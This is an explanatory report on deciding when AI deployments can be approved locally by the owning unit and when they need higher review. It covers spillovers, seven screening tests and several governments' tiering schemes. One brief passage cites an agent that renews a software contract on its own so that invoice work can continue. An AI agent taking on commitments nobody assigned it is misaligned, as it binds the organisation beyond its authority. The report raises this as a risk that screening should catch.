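# Deciding when an AI deployment's effects are contained enough for local approval

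## What does it mean for an AI deployment's effects to be contained?

An AI deployment is the regular use of an AI system for a task, such as drafting letters, sorting applications or flagging scans. Some organisations send every proposed deployment to a central committee, while others let a hospital department, business team, agency office or county approve its own. Local approval is quick, and the people who give it know the work, but it is harder to defend when the consequences fall on someone else.

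Two invented cases show the difference between contained and uncontained effects. A hospital's physiotherapy department wants a tool that turns a recording of its own staff meeting into a page of notes, which the department keeps in its own files. A mistake in the notes affects the people who were in the meeting, and they can correct it. The same hospital's emergency department wants a model that ranks patients waiting for a bed. The whole hospital shares these beds. Whenever the model moves an emergency patient up the list, another patient moves down, perhaps someone recovering from surgery whose doctors have never heard of the model.

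Each department is the *owning unit* of its deployment. An owning unit is the team, department, office or local authority that proposes a deployment and would run it. The surgical patient's longer wait is a *spillover*, an effect on people, budgets or systems outside the owning unit's responsibility. Spillovers can be good or bad, and economists call them externalities. *Local approval* is permission that the owning unit gives without a decision from a higher body. *Higher review* is examination by a body responsible for more of the people affected, which for the bed model might be a hospital-wide committee. *Screening* is a short first check that separates deployments like the meeting tool from those like the bed model before anyone spends time on a full examination.

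A deployment is *contained* when its foreseeable spillovers are too small to justify review above the owning unit. A contained deployment can still do harm. Containment depends on the unit as well as the software, so the same system may be contained for one unit and not for another. The bed model is not contained for the emergency department, but it may be for the hospital as a whole if no patient elsewhere waits longer because of it. The meeting tool would stop being contained if physiotherapy began recording joint meetings and circulating the notes as the official account of what other departments had promised.

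### Severity and spread

How badly an AI system can hurt a person and how far its effects spread are different questions, though discussions of AI risk often conflate them. The table separates them, again with invented examples.

| | Effects stay with the owning unit | Effects reach beyond the owning unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild for each person** | Notes of one department's meetings | A form-filling assistant whose output costs 600 staff in other departments two minutes of checking a day |
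| **Severe for some people** | A dose calculator that a dialysis unit uses only for its own patients | A model that ranks patients for beds shared by the whole hospital |

The dose calculator could kill someone, but the dialysis unit is responsible for every patient concerned, and its own clinicians prescribe the dose and see the result. The form-filling assistant could hardly hurt anyone, but it takes up 20 hours of other people's working time each day, and each person loses so little that nobody has much reason to complain.

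Either tool may deserve higher review. The unit that owns the dose calculator may lack the skill to test the software, and a hospital may reasonably want a second opinion wherever an error could be fatal. The unit could meet these concerns by bringing in outside experts while keeping the decision. A more thorough review would not help with the form-filling assistant, because its owner could study its own work for a year and still have no reason to count the 20 hours. Therefore, only the spread of a tool's effects bears on whether the owning unit should decide, though a dangerous tool with no spillovers still needs careful review.

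### Deciding locally or moving the decision up

Economists have studied this choice longest for governments, in fiscal federalism, the study of how to divide tasks between central and local levels. Much of the case for deciding locally rests on knowledge. Wallace Oates (2002) observed in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that a central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place and what a service costs there. Staff on a ward likewise know which alerts its nurses ignore and which hours are busiest. They can also act sooner, because they don't have to wait for a committee to meet, and can withdraw a bad tool just as fast. Tommasi and Weinschelbaum model the choice as a trade-off in which deciding centrally takes externalities into account, while deciding locally makes it easier to hold the decision-maker accountable.

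The case for moving a decision to a higher level of government is that the local decider does not bear all of its effects. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a survey of the field by Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), gives the example of residents who visit the next town's parks. If each town counts only the benefits to its own residents, it provides too little parkland. By the same logic, it will do too much of whatever harms its neighbours.

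Suppose the bed model saves emergency patients 80 hours of waiting a week but adds 130 hours for patients in other departments. The emergency department, counting only its own patients, would approve it. A committee responsible for all the patients would count a net loss of 50 hours and refuse. If the model added only 30 hours elsewhere, both would approve, and referring the decision to the committee would only delay it. In general, let *v* be the net benefit inside the owning unit and *s* the net spillover. The unit approves when *v* > 0 and the wider body approves when *v* + *s* > 0, so they disagree only if *s* has the opposite sign to *v* and is larger in size. This treats approval as a yes-or-no decision. In practice, the department also chooses settings, such as how much weight the model gives to time already waited, and even a small spillover can make its preferred setting differ from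 the hospital's.

The hospital and the department can also disagree about a good tool. If a system would take 10 hours a week of the department's time and save everyone else 60, the hospital would want it, but the department would have no reason to propose it. Screening cannot find such a tool because it starts from a proposal. For governments, Agrawal and colleagues describe a matching grant, in which the central government pays a share of the local cost and the share rises with the spillover. A hospital could do the same and leave the choice with the department. Moving the decision up to the hospital is therefore one of several ways to address spillovers.

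Oates describes one test of how local deciders behave when they are given more freedom. In the 1980s the US federal government passed some responsibility for environmental management to the states. The handful of studies that Oates knew of found no fall in spending on pollution abatement and no decline in environmental quality, although critics of such moves expect states to relax their standards to attract business. These findings suggest that states take care of their own territory. They are weaker evidence about how states treat the water that flows downstream to their neighbors, and Agrawal and colleagues name river pollution as an important source of harm across borders.

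### Fiscal equivalence, the decentralization theorem and subsidiarity

The economist Mancur Olson set out one of the field's founding rules in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). As *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* explains it, the area that benefits from a policy should match the boundaries of the government that runs and pays for it. If the benefits or costs extend further, that government has no reason to weigh the effects on outsiders. The bed model fails this rule because the emergency department would run it, the hospital pays for the beds, and patients from every department feel the result.

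Fiscal equivalence concerns who should decide, so a unit whose boundaries match perfectly can still treat some of its own people badly. *Fiscal Equivalence*, an article on the financing of police and courts, notes that a community can easily produce too much of a service when its members do not benefit equally. The same could happen in a hospital department, where a tool might suit the doctors and burden the clerks.

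Oates's decentralization theorem, published in 1972, is a more formal result. It concerns a public service whose benefits stay within separate areas, and it assumes that a given amount costs the same whichever level of government supplies it. Under these conditions, it is always at least as efficient for each local government to supply the efficient amount for its own area as for the central government to supply one uniform amount everywhere. Areas differ in what they want, so a single amount cannot suit all of them, and centralising brings no offsetting gain.

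The result depends heavily on those conditions. Koethenbuerger reduces them to two, no cost savings from centralising and no externalities between areas. *To Fragment or to Consolidate Jurisdictions* (Baleiras, 2001) adds that the theorem also assumes a fixed population, collective decisions that cost nothing to make, and a way of raising money that does no economic damage. AI tools can easily break the cost condition, since twenty departments that each test the security of the same product will spend far more than one central team. That is a good reason to test centrally, but it is unrelated to spillovers, and the departments could still decide whether to use the product.

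Once there are spillovers, the theorem no longer gives an answer, and the benefits of local and central choice have to be weighed against each other. Agrawal and colleagues report a model by Besley and Coate in which two communities want different amounts of a service. Local choice is better when spillovers are weak, because the gain from fitting the service to each community exceeds the loss from ignoring the neighbour, and central choice is better when spillovers are strong. The definition of a contained deployment likewise allows small spillovers. However, Koethenbuerger's *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) identifies conditions under which a rise in spillovers narrows the advantage of central choice. This can happen when local governments spend more on the service than the centre would, because residents then gain more from their neighbours' spending.

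European Union law has a related rule called subsidiarity, set out in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. In areas that do not belong exclusively to the Union, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective at central, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". In a case on the legal protection of biotechnological inventions, the Court of Justice accepted Union action because the scope of that protection had immediate effects on trade between member states.

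*Subsidiarity in Global Governance* (Jachtenfuchs and Krisch, 2016) describes subsidiarity as a "rebuttable presumption for the local", under which decisions stay at the lower level unless someone gives a good reason to move them. It warns that the principle has little effect if it is loosely specified, so it matters what counts as a good reason. European case law supports this warning. Panara's *Subsidiarity vs. Autonomy in the EU* examines the dispute over the Working Time Directive, in which the United Kingdom wanted the Community to show that its action was needed. The Court instead accepted the Council's view that conditions for workers required harmonising. Since states acting separately cannot harmonise conditions, accepting that view was enough to justify Community action. Panara infers that subsidiarity serves efficient government and protects local autonomy only as far as efficiency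 allows. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, a 2021 working paper found that the Court had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. National parliaments have formally forced a review of a proposal three times, and the Commission withdrew one of those proposals.

An approval policy has to be based on where the effects of the particular deployment fall. If a hospital instead states its objective as "one consistent way of using AI on every ward", no department can achieve that alone, so every tool goes to the centre for approval, whether or not it has spillovers.

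### Units inside one organisation

These arguments concern governments, which have their own voters, taxes and legal powers. They apply well to a county that buys an AI system, but they don't apply well to a hospital department or a business team, because it shares an employer, a budget and legal liability with other departments or teams.

Higher review has fewer drawbacks than the decentralization theorem suggests, because a hospital committee can admit a tool on one ward and refuse it on the next. The theorem counts uniformity as the disadvantage of deciding centrally, and Oates defends the assumption that central decisions are uniform by pointing to poor information at the centre and political pressure for equal treatment. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, objects that Oates makes central provision uniform by definition, whereas real central governments often give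 an official in the field discretion to adapt a policy to local conditions. A head of department is more like that official than like an elected mayor, because the hospital has lent the power to approve and can take it back. Local approval still has the advantages of better information and less delay, but these do not give the department a right to decide.

The head of the emergency department also answers to the hospital's management rather than to voters, as a local government does. If management judges the head on emergency waiting times, the head may have as strong an incentive to overlook surgical patients as a local government has to overlook outsiders. Departments can bargain with each other over such effects. Agrawal and colleagues discuss, as perhaps an idiosyncratic exception, a model by Wellisch in which communities make voluntary payments to one another and reach an efficient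 result despite spillovers. Departments in the same hospital should find such deals easier to make than towns do. But the surgeons can bargain over the bed model only if they know it exists, and local approval doesn't require anyone to tell them.

The shared budget raises a harder problem. Oates insists that local governments need "hard budget constraints", meaning that they pay for their own programmes and cannot expect a rescue from above. Departments seldom work under such a constraint. The hospital may pay for the licence, the technical support and any damages if a patient sues, so other departments bear some of the cost of a mistake. A workable approach is for the employer to deal with ordinary shared liability once, through common rules on purchasing, data protection and insurance, and to count liability as a spillover only when a deployment adds an unusual exposure. If all shared liability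 counted, no deployment would ever be contained, since even the meeting tool could leak a recording and bring a claim. This rule is a judgement about how to keep the idea of containment usable, and does not come from the theory of federalism.

A common employer at least guarantees that some higher body is responsible for both sides. The hospital's committee is responsible for both emergency and surgical patients, so it can weigh one group's wait against the other's. But if the bed model leads ambulances to take patients to the hospital across town, the committee isn't responsible for those patients. Higher review would then have to come from a regional health authority or an agreement between the two hospitals.

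## Which facts show that effects will leave the unit?

The bed model's spillover depends on who else in the hospital needs beds, how full the wards are and who acts on the model's ranking. The seven tests below collect facts of this kind, which a supplier's description of the software does not cover. Tests 1 to 5 can establish that an effect leaves the owning unit, while tests 6 and 7 concern how long a spillover would last and how large it could become.

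| Test | Exact question | Evidence that answers it | Who outside the unit can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Affected people** | Will the tool make anyone better or worse off for whom the approver is not responsible? | A list of everyone affected, including people who never use the tool, compared with the approver's own patients, staff and budget | The head of the department responsible for those people |
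| **2. Shared resources** | Does the tool draw on, or change who gets, a queue, budget, workforce or infrastructure that other units also use? | The rule for sharing the resource, and how full it is at its busiest | The person who runs the resource, such as the bed manager |
| **3. Reused outputs** | Will anyone outside the unit use the output in their own decisions, records or systems? | Distribution lists, data feeds and access logs | The owner of the record or system that receives the output |
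| **4. Other owners' systems** | Can the tool create, change or delete anything in a system or dataset that another unit owns? | The permissions on the tool's account | The administrator of that system |
| **5. Binding commitments** | Could the tool commit the whole organisation to a contract, legal position or public statement, or expose it to an unusual liability or loss of reputation? | Signing authority, supplier terms and a list of outputs that reach the public | Legal, purchasing or communications staff |
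| **6. Control** | Can the unit detect unwanted effects, stop them and reverse them without anyone else's help? | A measurement that would reveal the effect, and a record of a rehearsed shutdown and repair | The people who would feel the effect, and the IT staff who would restore the data |
| **7. Growth** | Would people outside the unit be affected more if use rose tenfold or every similar unit adopted the tool? | Forecast volumes, spare capacity and the number of units that could copy the tool | The central IT or purchasing office |

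Someone outside the unit should confirm each answer, because the unit wants its tool approved and may not see what happens elsewhere. Not every official procedure requires this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which applies to Australian government agencies, allows an officer from the business area that wants the tool to complete the assessment, and makes consulting experts optional. When nobody knows the answer, it is safest to treat it as a yes until someone finds out. Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026), a short checklist for low-risk trials, requires the full assessment for a "maybe" as well as a "yes".

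### Five ways an effect leaves the unit

The question about *affected people* restates the definition of a spillover, and the next four tests mainly help to find people whom the first answer missed. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests a workshop with a diverse team to identify everyone affected directly or indirectly. The resulting list can still miss people if the unit starts from its own records. For example, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a set of questions for federal departments that automate decisions, officials state what proportion of clients the system will apply to. If they choose any band below 100%, they must also state whether exclusion from the tool could harm anyone. An emergency department could truthfully answer that the bed model applies to 100% of its patients, and so skip the question most likely to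 make it consider the surgical ward.

The test can also send too many deployments to higher review, since almost any tool affects somebody outside the unit. For example, a clearer discharge letter saves a family doctor half a minute, but that effect doesn't justify higher review.

A *shared resource* carries effects from one unit to another when it is scarce. Suppose the hospital has 400 beds. If 340 are occupied, the model can move an emergency patient to the top of the list without making anyone else wait. If all 400 are occupied and twelve patients are waiting, moving one patient up the list delays someone else. Answering yes to whether a deployment uses a shared resource therefore wrongly suggests that effects will leave the unit when there is plenty to spare, as when the meeting tool sends audio over the hospital's network.

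An answer of no can mislead when the tool has no visible connection to the resource. If a general clinic's tool for reading heart tracings finds more possible abnormalities, cardiology receives more referrals, even though the software isn't connected to cardiology's appointment system. Working time is easy to miss because no budget records the hours that the form-filling assistant takes from other departments. Computing capacity can also run short. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the risk that AI agents, which choose and carry out actions through software tools, overwhelm outside systems with requests.

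*Reused outputs* carry errors to people who may not know that an AI system produced them. IMDA describes a supply chain in which an invented stock figure could lead later steps to order too much or too little. Queensland's checklist requires the full assessment for any output that goes to another system without a human check, even if it only passes between two teams in the same department. A check makes errors less likely, but the output still leaves the unit, so it still counts as reused.

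The Queensland Government's *FAIRA framework*, the full version of the assessment, requires teams to identify where a system connects to others upstream and downstream. This helps identify automatic feeds but not outputs sent as email attachments. Distribution lists overstate reuse when nobody reads the report, and they leave out anyone a colleague later forwards it to.

For *other owners' systems*, the main distinction is between read and write access. IMDA points out that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter it. The Canadian form is coarser, with a single yes-or-no question on whether the system will interface with other IT systems. The account's permissions are better evidence than a description of the task, though tracing them through an agent's tools requires a separate method. Permissions also change, and OpenAI warns in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026)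 that a connector that is read-only today may gain write access after an update.

A no on this test is weak evidence of containment. The bed model might be unable to change any record and still determine who gets a bed, because the bed manager follows its list. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an agent, says that recommendations can have serious effects even if the system executes nothing. Reading data can also do harm, because a disclosure of sensitive data can't always be undone. A yes can be trivial. For example, an agent that books a room in the hospital's shared calendar changes a record that its unit doesn't own, as any employee might.

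OpenAI illustrates *binding commitments* with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal is a new contract, and nobody assigned the agent to make contracts. A spending limit is therefore not enough to settle this test, and someone in purchasing or legal services has to confirm what the tool may agree to.

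Reputation is harder to judge because almost any failure could embarrass the whole organisation. The Digital Transformation Agency's scale of reputational damage has isolated, quickly explained problems at the low end and a minister's loss of confidence at the high end. The scale measures severity, and if every level on it counted, no tool would be contained, as with shared liability. A more usable rule is to count reputation only when outsiders would take the output as the organisation's own word. That would include a public chatbot but not a draft that staff rewrite before sending. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a chatbot that helps people apply for services would rate as high risk and go to the state's AI Review Committee, partly because it can influence the advice people receive.

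### How long and how large

*Control* and *growth* cannot establish a spillover by themselves. The total harm outside the unit is *n* × *h* × *w*, where *n* is the number of people outside the unit whom the tool harms, *h* is the average harm to each of them per week, and *w* is the number of weeks before somebody stops it. The form-filling assistant takes ten minutes a week from each of 600 people, or 100 hours a week in all. If its owner finds out after four weeks, other departments have lost 400 hours, and after half a year they have lost 2,600. For the meeting tool, *n* is zero, so the total stays at zero however long a mistake lasts.

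Irreversibility therefore describes how severe and lasting an effect is. The dialysis unit's dose calculator could do permanent harm without affecting anything outside the unit. An effect can also spread widely and be easy to reverse. IMDA's example of a reversible action is an agent scheduling meetings, since it can reschedule after an error. If the invitations went to other departments, however, their staff would have rearranged their day twice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes its four impact levels by reversibility and expected duration, so a project's level is a poor guide to where its effects fall.

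Detecting, stopping and reversing an effect each need separate evidence. Detection requires data from the place where the effect occurs. The emergency department's records would show its patients waiting less, but not the longer waits on the surgical ward. As Cuneo and colleagues note, an absence of incidents is informative only where monitoring could have revealed a failure.

Stopping an agent can take more than ending its task. OpenAI explains that another service may still hold a valid access token (a kind of digital pass) after the task ends, and that cancelling the agent's credentials does not stop work already under way. Undoing the damage may also require other people's work. If only the central IT team can restore records that a tool has damaged, every failure takes up that team's time. In that case, the unit's lack of control does indicate a spillover, which asking about shared resources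 should also reveal.

A spillover does not always grow in proportion to a tool's use. Suppose the heart-tracing tool sends cardiology two extra patients a week from each clinic, and cardiology has ten spare appointments a week. Five clinics can use the tool without delaying anyone, but a sixth brings the extra referrals to twelve a week, and a waiting list starts to build. None of the six could have discovered this by studying only its own use, which is one reason units underestimate effects that accumulate. Tools in different organisations can also respond to each other. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents that observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones.

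The growth test gives a false positive when copying a deployment would multiply only its internal effects. If twenty departments adopt the meeting tool and each keeps its own notes, the hospital has twenty contained deployments. Copying can also reduce spillover. Departments that exchange forms might spend less time correcting each other's work if they all used the same form-filling assistant.

### The bed model and the meeting summariser

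The table assumes that the bed model only produces a ranking, which the bed manager follows, and that the meeting summariser saves its notes in physiotherapy's own folder.

| Test | Bed-ranking model (emergency department) | Meeting summariser (physiotherapy) |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Affected people** | Yes. Patients in other departments wait longer. | No, while only the department's own staff attend. |
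| **2. Shared resources** | Yes. All departments compete for the beds. | Only network capacity, which is plentiful. |
| **3. Reused outputs** | Yes. The bed manager allocates beds from the ranking. | No, while the notes stay in the department. |
| **4. Other owners' systems** | No. The model cannot alter bed records. | No. The tool writes only to the department's folder. |
| **5. Binding commitments** | Possibly. The hospital might have to defend the order in which patients get beds. | No. Common rules cover the risk of a leaked recording. |
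| **6. Control** | In part. The department can switch the model off, but it cannot see delays elsewhere or give back lost time. | Yes. People who were at the meeting can find and correct mistakes. |
| **7. Growth** | Yes. Ranking more emergency patients would delay more people elsewhere, and a rival model in surgery would compete with it. | No. Each copy would affect only the department that used it. |

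The only reassuring answer about the bed model is that it cannot change anyone's records. That answer is also the least informative, because a reviewer who looked only at permissions would put the model in the same class as the meeting summariser.

### What published criteria leave out

Official checklists and research proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain several of these tests, but they were mostly designed to find uses that could do serious harm. For instance, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends criteria lawmakers could use to decide which systems need an independent evaluation. The criteria include the severity and reversibility of harm, sensitive data, autonomy, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether people can contest a decision. The table compares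 them with four sets of government criteria.

| Published criteria | Tests covered at least in part | Tests omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency: scope criteria and risk categories | Affected people, binding commitments, control | Shared resources, reused outputs, other owners' systems, growth |
| Queensland Government: checklist for trials | Affected people, reused outputs, other owners' systems, binding commitments, control, growth | Shared resources |
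| Government of Canada: assessment questions | Affected people, reused outputs, other owners' systems, binding commitments, control | Shared resources, growth |
| IMDA: risk factors for agents | Shared resources (computing only), other owners' systems, binding commitments, control | Affected people, reused outputs, growth |
| Kalkar and colleagues: criteria for independent evaluation | Affected people, control | Shared resources, reused outputs, other owners' systems, binding commitments, growth |

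The clearest gap is that none of the five lists covers shared queues, budgets or workforces. Cuneo and colleagues come closest, writing that shared dependencies and "capacity contention" may require an assessment across several deployments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves decisions.

The lists often cover the other tests thinly. Queensland's nearest equivalent to the growth test is a question about whether the system is used across the whole of government, which would not detect six clinics adopting the same tool one by one. The lists that deal with affected people cover who they are, how many there are and how badly the tool could hurt them, but not whether the approver is responsible for them. A national government may have little need for that question when it assesses risks to its own citizens, but a hospital needs it to decide between local approval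 and higher review.

Criteria based on a tool's subject matter fill part of the gap. White House memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that the memorandum presumes AI to be high-impact when it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. In a federal hospital, this would probably cover a bed-allocation model that ranked patients by clinical need. But the presumption would apply because the subject is medical, and reviewers could establish that the model ranks emergency patients accurately without examining what happens to anyone else.

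Such criteria can also cover too many deployments. Queensland lists health among its high-risk settings, so a literal reader would require the full assessment even for physiotherapy's meeting notes. IMDA, by contrast, gives an agent that summarises internal meetings as an example of low impact. The criteria are more likely to miss the form-filling assistant. If its forms contained no personal data, an Australian agency might judge the loss of two minutes per person insignificant and leave the tool out of scope, whereas Queensland's rule on unchecked output between teams would cover it.

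An organisation that already uses one of these lists can keep it and add the missing questions, starting with who is responsible for the people affected and which resources the tool shares with other units.

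## How do tiering schemes decide who approves?

After screening a deployment, an organisation must decide what should follow from the answers. Many organisations use *tiers*, classes of deployment that differ in how deeply they need review and who must approve them. A tiering scheme needs a rule for sorting deployments into tiers and a rule for who approves each tier, and either rule can fail. A hospital might place the bed model in its top tier but still let the emergency department approve it. Or it might have an excellent committee that never hears of the model because the model scored low on a questionnaire.

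### Adding up points

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment uses points to assign each system one of four levels. In the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described in May 2026, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The total is the raw impact score, and its share of 169 determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

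Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, deducts 15% from its raw score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the questionnaire supports, sets the approver for each level. Under the 2023 version, a Level III system needed approval from the deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department. A Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. Levels I and II needed no approval. The table applies these rules to invented scores, and "strong mitigation" means 62 points or more.

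| Illustration | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level | Approver in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 88, weak mitigation | 88 | 52% | III | Deputy head |
| Raw score of 88, strong mitigation | 74.8 | 44% | II | None |
| Raw score of 140, weak mitigation | 140 | 83% | IV | Treasury Board |
| Raw score of 140, strong mitigation | 119 | 70% | III | Deputy head |
| Full marks for impact, zero elsewhere, weak mitigation | 52 | 31% | II | None |
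| Full marks for data, zero elsewhere, weak mitigation | 55 | 33% | II | None |

The deduction matters most just above a boundary. It moves any project with a raw score between 51% and about 58% down to Level II, where nobody above the programme has to approve it. Between 76% and about 88%, it means the deputy head approves the project instead of the Treasury Board. In the Government of Canada's 2025 list of questions, the mitigation section covers measures such as logging changes to the model, recording when staff override it and de-identifying personal data. These make mistakes easier to find and less damaging, but they would not shorten the wait for surgical patients in another department whom a bed model moves down the list.

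The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Suppose a project would score 92 points (54%) with full information, but its team cannot answer questions that account for 8 of those points. The project then scores 84 (just under 50%) and drops from Level III to Level II. A unit usually knows least about what happens outside it, so this instruction is especially likely to hide spillovers. Queensland's checklist has the opposite rule, under which a "maybe" counts as a yes.

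The instruction is less harmful if the team fills the gaps later. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and the second assessment is supposed to reflect the system as built. But a missing answer about another department's workload will be filled in only if someone has found it out in the meantime.

Even complete answers would give little information about how far a system's effects spread. Besides the questions on the share of clients and on links to other IT systems, the 2025 list includes one on major impacts on staff and one on whether one part of the organisation developed the system and another uses it. The 65 risk questions carry 169 points in total, so each is worth at most 2.6 points on average, and a handful of them can rarely change the level.

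Many tools never receive a score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The form-filling assistant makes no such decision, so nobody would have to complete the questionnaire for it.

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing the workload of employment insurance claims. The new process gives priority to active claims, and the system's raw score of 30 puts it at Level I. Like the bed model, the system changes the order of a queue, but here one department probably answers for all the claimants, so the effect may stay within the owning unit. Level I could therefore be right, but the score would have been much the same if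 another department were responsible for the people who had to wait longer.

Officials have also considered different approvers for the same levels. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft guide, would have sent Levels II and III to a government-wide architecture review board. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve Levels I and II, with no change to the approvers for III and IV. A Level II system would have needed approval from a central board under the early draft, no approval under the 2023 directive, and approval from the programme's assistant deputy minister under the 2024 proposal. The 2024 proposal would have made local approval explicit, since it named as approver the official who was normally already responsible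 for completing the assessment.

### When one answer should be enough

The Canadian total is an *additive score*, so low scores on some questions can offset a high score on another. The alternative is a *trigger rule*, which sends a proposal to higher review if it meets any one listed condition.

A project that scored all 52 points for impact and none in the other five areas would be at Level II, even with the worst answers on matters such as rights, health, reversibility and duration. This case is extreme, because a system with such effects would probably also use personal data and score points elsewhere. The project would need about 35 more points to reach Level III, or 30% of those available in the other areas. Even so, no answer about impact is enough by itself to send a project to the deputy head.

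Under additive scoring, a proposal goes to a higher level for approval when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *T*, where each *x* is an answer, each *w* is its weight and *T* is the threshold. One answer is enough by itself only if its maximum contribution reaches *T*. Under a trigger rule, each listed answer has its own threshold, and passing any one of them sends the proposal to the higher level.

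Suppose a hospital's form has ten questions worth up to 10 points each, and proposals scoring 40 or more go to the central committee. The bed model gets 9 points for affected people, 9 for shared resources and 2 for each of the other eight questions. Its total is 34, so the emergency department may approve it. The low scores might reflect ordinary data and a simple algorithm, but neither shortens a surgical patient's wait for a bed. Adding scores makes sense when they measure parts of the same quantity, such as hours lost in several departments, but much less sense when a low score for data security can offset a high score for affected people.

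Trigger rules have the opposite weakness, because every added condition is another chance to refer a contained deployment by mistake. If a form has ten triggers, and each independently flags 5% of contained deployments, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, will go to higher review unnecessarily. The false alarms would probably overlap, making the share lower, but a long list can still overload a committee. A trigger rule can also miss a deployment whose answers are all moderately worrying, which an additive score would catch. An organisation can use a short list of triggers to decide who approves and a score to decide how thorough the review should be.

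US federal agencies use a trigger rule to identify "high-impact" AI. It appears in memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

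- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

One such effect is enough to make a use high-impact, whatever the answers elsewhere, provided the output is also a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum's list of definitions does not include "principal basis", but the word "a" implies that a decision can have more than one. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so a department cannot avoid the label simply by having someone sign off each result.

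The term "principal basis" still leaves room for argument. If the bed manager always follows the model's ranking, the ranking is plainly a principal basis for allocating beds. If the manager also reads reports from the wards, the emergency department could call the ranking just one input among several, even if almost the same patients ended up waiting. The wording also leaves out losses that do not result from a decision, such as the time staff lose when they spend two minutes checking a form.

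### Taking a deployment out of the higher tier

A strict trigger achieves little if the unit can easily exempt itself. M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. An "appropriate agency official" can determine that a particular listed use is not high-impact. The official must put this determination in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official who promotes and oversees the agency's use of AI. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination at any time.

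A waiver excuses a high-impact use from one or more of the required safeguards. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other officials, and cannot delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also recertify each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days.

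A lower-level official can therefore grant the broader exemption, because a determination that a use is not high-impact removes every safeguard that depends on the label, while a waiver may remove only one. The memorandum does not bar the official who wants the system from making that determination. The main protections are that the Chief AI Officer tracks determinations centrally and that the agency must publish a summary of each one with its justification. These protections help only if someone reads the records or summaries and knows enough about the deployment to object.

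The European Union gives a similar power to the supplier. Its AI Act treats the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk, and imposes additional duties on the providers of systems for those uses. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that its own system is exempt. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must also meet at least one of four conditions:

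- It performs only a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in decision-making, and does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the exemption. The European Commission had proposed that providers no longer register exempted systems, but the Council and Parliament retained the duty. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers must now supply less information when they register. They must also document the assessment behind the exemption. The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

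The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep the exemption narrow. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard report that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. According to Gowling WLG, a provider also cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into modules. If an AI agent sorts documents, summarises them and recommends a candidate for a job, the sorting alone could qualify for the exemption, but the provider must assess the combined system. Freshfields describes a limited exception for separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

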